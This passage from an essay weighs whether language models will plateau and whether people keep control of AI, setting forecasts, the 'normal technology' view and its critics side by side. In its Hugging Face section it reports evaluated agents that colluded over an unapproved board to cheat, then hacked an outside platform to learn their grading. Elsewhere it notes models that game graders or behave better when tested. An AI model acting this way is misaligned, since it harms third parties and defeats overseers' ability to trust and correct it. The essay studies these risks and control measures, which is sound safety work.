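Aaronson's own test has a weakness. People in 2006 may have been wrong about what it takes to solve a Millennium problem, just as earlier generations were wrong about chess. Discovering such a mistake is a good reason to change one's criteria, but a sceptic could give this reason after every new success. It is persuasive only if the sceptic also says which future feats would count.

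One can also accuse enthusiasts of changing their measure of progress to suit their view. When OpenAI's prediction loss hardly improved for almost three years, they could point to exam scores. When the exams became too easy, they could point to time horizons, and when METR ran out of long tasks, to mathematics. Each switch had a good reason, since the old measure had stopped working or had missed real progress. But someone who always switches to a measure that is still improving will never notice a plateau. Enthusiasts can also change what their terms mean. Aaronson writes that the Singularity has already started but is very unevenly distributed, whereas the term used to mean a change so sweeping that nobody would need to ask whether it had begun.

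### How forecasts moved

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. In June 2026, Alexander defined it as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel in April and May about a harder milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median forecaster with an excellent record said 2047. *METR Time Horizons*, which relied mostly on one steep trend, had suggested a median of about three years.

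Opinion has moved in more than one direction. The group behind *AI 2027* had lengthened its estimates by June 2026, when Scott Alexander endorsed the newer dates over the original ones on Astral Codex Ten. He still listed several ways AGI could come later than he expected, including that models might need real continual learning, or that a worldwide shortage of computation around 2028 might slow research more than he thought.

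METR's assessment of Anthropic then led many people to expect AGI sooner. Davidson came to think early automation of AI research was much more likely, but a runaway acceleration afterwards only moderately more likely. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Naam replied two weeks later that data from inside OpenAI and Google showed far slower progress on real work. If Todd's extrapolation is roughly right, by the summer of 2027 Anthropic's staff should be letting Claude decide what to research as well as run the experiments.

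## Would better language models threaten human primacy?

A company that lets a model choose its research projects still controls the model as long as the staff can overrule it and undo what it did. Many people expect staff somewhere to lose that ability if language models keep improving. Others think people can stay in charge of much better models. Some people who expect a plateau, including Ruthenis, are as frightened as those who don't.

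### The argument in four premises

The usual case for a threat to human primacy goes like this.

1. Language models will keep improving.
2. The improvement will reach the abilities needed to override people, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people and carrying out long plans.
3. Some systems will use those abilities against people's wishes, because of aims they acquired in training or because a user told them to.
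4. People won't be able to stop these systems or reverse what they have done.

A user's instructions threaten human primacy only if the user can't stop the system, as when a criminal releases an agent and loses control of it. A dictator with obedient machines would be a different kind of disaster, because a human would still be in control.

The conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If the first premise has a 70% chance of being true, and each later one has a 70% chance given that those before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 24%. That would still be an enormous risk, and it covers only one way of losing primacy.

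Most people who predict a plateau reject the argument at the start. Ruthenis doesn't expect language models to become general enough to take over. Farrell and colleagues object to the idea that a model could develop motives, though their comparison with printing and libraries still allows for plenty of misuse. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) accept the whole argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

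Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that people can keep control of AI as it improves. They accept that its capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but dispute nearly all the rest of the argument that people will lose control.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They predict that the largest effects will take decades.

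The prediction depends on separating new methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. A sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in products or their use. Factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and reorganize the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

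Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

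Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the danger from AI depends on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than on whether AI becomes more intelligent than people. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so it should be compared with people who are using AI. In chess, a person adds almost nothing to the machine, because speed of calculation decides the game, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

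Even so, a capable system might gain power and use it badly. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power, using methods from other kinds of engineering. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically when something goes wrong. Audits and simpler, more reliable AI systems can help monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they think that would lead either to rubber-stamping or to defeat by less careful competitors. In the future they describe, more and more human work consists of telling machines what to do and overseeing them.

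Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. Similarly, when astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, further measurements could settle whether it would hit, whereas no measurement can settle the chance of a nuclear war in this way.

In the best-known story of misalignment, an AI told to make paperclips turns all the world's resources into them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give such a system that much power. If a robot sent to the store for paperclips ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They expect that every system will have to do well at less important work before anyone trusts it with more important work. They consider deception, in which a system behaves well only until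 it has power, an engineering problem, and they expect that better AI will also help to detect it.

They present all this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and leave out military AI. They also expect people and companies that use AI for their own ends to cause serious harm, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of a free press.

The best reply comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that the boldest users, not the most careful hospitals, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that they mostly bypassed their institutions to do so. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are governments, armies and the AI companies themselves. An AI company can use a new model for research without waiting for customers to rearrange their factories.

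The AI Futures Project also disputes the limit on how fast AI can learn from the world. Teenagers learn to drive in months, so self-driving cars took two decades partly because today's systems need so much data. If sceptics are right that language models can't learn as efficiently as people, this limit may apply to language models but not to whatever replaces them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, or that the same methods of control will work. Electricity also spread slowly, but AI systems, unlike power stations, have looked for information about how they were being graded.

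### Four possible futures

Whether language models plateau and whether people lose primacy are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | People keep primacy | People lose primacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Generality plateaus** | Models become useful tools, and staff can overrule them | Fast copies, a successor to language models, or slow dependence on machines takes control out of human hands |
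| **Generality keeps growing** | Models surpass people at most work, but people can still limit and reverse what they do | Very capable systems act against people's wishes, and nobody can stop them |

These futures are all logically possible, but not necessarily equally likely. A plateau would remove some dangers, such as a language model inventing weapons nobody has thought of, but it would leave at least three others.

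### Many copies without a new idea

In Ruthenis's sleepwalking singularity, language models get very fast at familiar work but never produce a new idea. They might still do great harm, because people have already written at length about fraud, propaganda and breaking into computers, and a company can run the same model many times at once. If 100,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, they would do as much in a week as about 90,000 people do in a year.

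But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy may fool all 100,000. People fighting back will also keep changing the situation until it no longer resembles the training data, and these models are supposed to fail in situations like that. And the copies run on chips that somebody owns and can switch off. These are good reasons to agree with Ruthenis that such a system probably wouldn't kill everyone.

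They are weaker reasons to expect no serious damage, because a defender has to fix a weakness in every computer that has it, while an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat in the evaluation. The attack grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents joined it. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out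 how the evaluation was grading them.

The agents didn't need general intelligence to do this. Hacking suits current training methods because a program can often check whether an attempt has worked. Sceptics who think such training improves only checkable skills should therefore expect models to keep getting better at hacking even if their general abilities plateau.

The agents didn't need to be hostile to people, either. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more sensitive to what its grader would reward during reinforcement learning. A strong habit of that kind, combined with skill at hacking, could lead an agent to attack a company that has nothing to do with the grader's purpose. So the incident is good evidence that systems will sometimes use dangerous abilities against people's wishes.

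The incident is much weaker evidence that people couldn't stop the agents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, point out that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. They had predicted that bad behavior would become visible early, while still fairly harmless, and they count the incident as support for that prediction. Still, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began getting loose within OpenAI in May, and the company didn't start to disclose this to the public until the end of July.

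Kapoor and Narayanan also admit several mistakes. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they paid too little attention to what could go wrong before a model's release. They also underestimated how quickly a model with uneven skills could become good at one thing, such as hacking.

The second mistake damages an important part of their original argument, that systems would earn access to important things by behaving well in less important jobs. These agents took access to Hugging Face without permission during a test, before any customer could decide whether to trust them.

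Many security specialists blamed OpenAI's poor precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups have a point, but that extra money would do more good if companies spent it on control. They say that known methods of control would have prevented this attack, though controlling more capable agents will take new research. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. This is a reasonable defence of the normal-technology view, but it means that people will keep control only if companies use the available methods. OpenAI had not used them, despite having more money and expertise than almost anyone.

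### A successor on the same hardware

Suppose language models stall and somebody then finds a better way for machines to learn. By then, companies will have filled enormous data centers with chips for language models. If training the successor took a hundredth of the computation, a data center built for four-month training runs could train it in just over a day. The owner could then run very many copies at once.

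Scott Alexander and his readers debated in 2026 whether the need for a new approach would give people much more time. One argument was that companies have little reason to search hard for one while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, they would all have to search at once, with many more researchers and chips than anyone had when the transformer was invented, and this could end the plateau sooner.

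A collapse in AI investment might not scatter these resources either. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expected surviving companies such as Google to hire the researchers and acquire the nearly finished data centers of those that failed.

None of this shows researchers what idea is missing, and finding it might take thirty years. Chips that suit transformers might not suit a machine built on the new idea, and the first version would probably be weak. A participant in the 2026 debate imagined a machine that learns on the job a hundred times more slowly than a person, needing to see a task 500 to 1,000 times when a person might need five or ten. No employer would want it, so researchers might have years to study it before this kind of machine became dangerous.

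That reassurance depends on where the machine practices. A thousand demonstrations could take months in an office but minutes in a simulation, so a company might turn a poor learner into a capable system without ever selling the early versions. People outside the company would then see the system only once it worked well.

This is the route that frightens Ruthenis, and it doesn't need language models to improve at all.

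### Losing influence a little at a time

People could also lose primacy without an attack or a breakthrough. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As machines take over more of this work, institutions have less reason to do what people want, though each step can look sensible to the person who takes it.

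A city might use a language model to draft decisions on building permits and, at first, have experienced planners correct the drafts. If the drafts were usually good, the city might not replace planners who retired. Fifteen years later, the law would still allow officials to overrule the model, but nobody left in the office could tell when they should.

A plateau wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the model in the example never has to improve. Work could keep passing to machines for years after progress stopped.

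There are two good objections. If models plateaued short of AGI, people would still be better than machines at some valuable work, and institutions would still need them for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into overseeing AI, as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. They take slow social damage from AI very seriously but think it is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

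Whether oversight preserves human primacy depends on how much the overseers can do. An official who has to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, and can do little more than the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. The city could check whether it still had control by switching the model off for a week every year. If the planners could run the office without the model, the city could still decide to stop using it.

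### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models published in August 2026, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the report.

Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone undetected. If a model did have this problem, Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

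METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

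Whether the models plateau therefore matters for safety. The main reason for calling the risk low will remain true only if their dangerous abilities stop growing. Otherwise, companies will eventually need to rely on safeguards and alignment training, which the reviewers found less persuasive.

A plateau in generality might not be enough to protect human primacy, because the reviewers' reasoning depends on particular abilities, such as hacking, hiding and coordinating with other copies. The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed considerable skill at hacking and coordinating but were poor at hiding. Further training could fix that weakness without making them any better at inventing scientific concepts. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

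The reason may already be getting weaker. In November, METR assessed the danger from AI that does AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much more access to Anthropic's data than before. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for a company that calls its models safe because they lack certain abilities, since it has to be able to tell when they gain them.

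### What ignorance means for preparation

If nobody understands what language models are, progress may be slower than companies hope, but it is also harder to show that a model is safe. A sceptic who argues that these systems are too mysterious to improve therefore can't consistently claim that they are obviously harmless.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. She also worries that people are planning for independent auditors before anyone has worked out what the auditors should check.

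People have sometimes controlled machines before they understood them well. Exploding boilers killed many passengers on nineteenth-century steamboats, and inspections and pressure limits helped even though engineers still disagreed about why boilers burst. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of history in mind. But a boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, while a language model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

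Preparation therefore has to cover both a plateau and continued progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody gives a plateau an 80% chance. If it happens, the chance of losing primacy is 5%, and otherwise it is 30%. The overall risk is then

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

Six of the ten percentage points of risk come from the less likely future, in which models keep improving. Proof of a plateau would still leave a 5% risk, half the current estimate.

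If models stall, researchers may have many years to prepare for a successor, but otherwise the useful work has to happen soon. It therefore makes sense to do that work first, as long as it won't cause much harm if models do stall. For example, securing the environments in which companies test their agents would have helped in July 2026, and a company would want to do it even if its models never improved again.

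Some other measures are harder to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that keeping powerful models in a few hands could help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would mostly concentrate power. Making the models widely available would spread power but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They think publishing more evidence about AI's risks is useful in either case. Cotra also wants more evidence published, because outsiders can't develop safety standards from judgments they can't check.

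*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that a plateau would give safety researchers more time but less money and credibility. People would dismiss their earlier warnings as advertising for AI companies, and funders and talented students would lose interest. The post suggests working out why language models fell short, so that researchers can better judge whether the next promising approach is the dangerous one. Researchers can also protect their credibility now by saying that a plateau is possible and that their concerns don't all depend on language models.

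Some safety methods will work only on today's kind of system. For example, reading a chain of thought won't help with a successor that doesn't write one. Other methods should help with both kinds, such as limiting which computers a system can reach, keeping its actions reversible, and keeping staff who can do the work without it.
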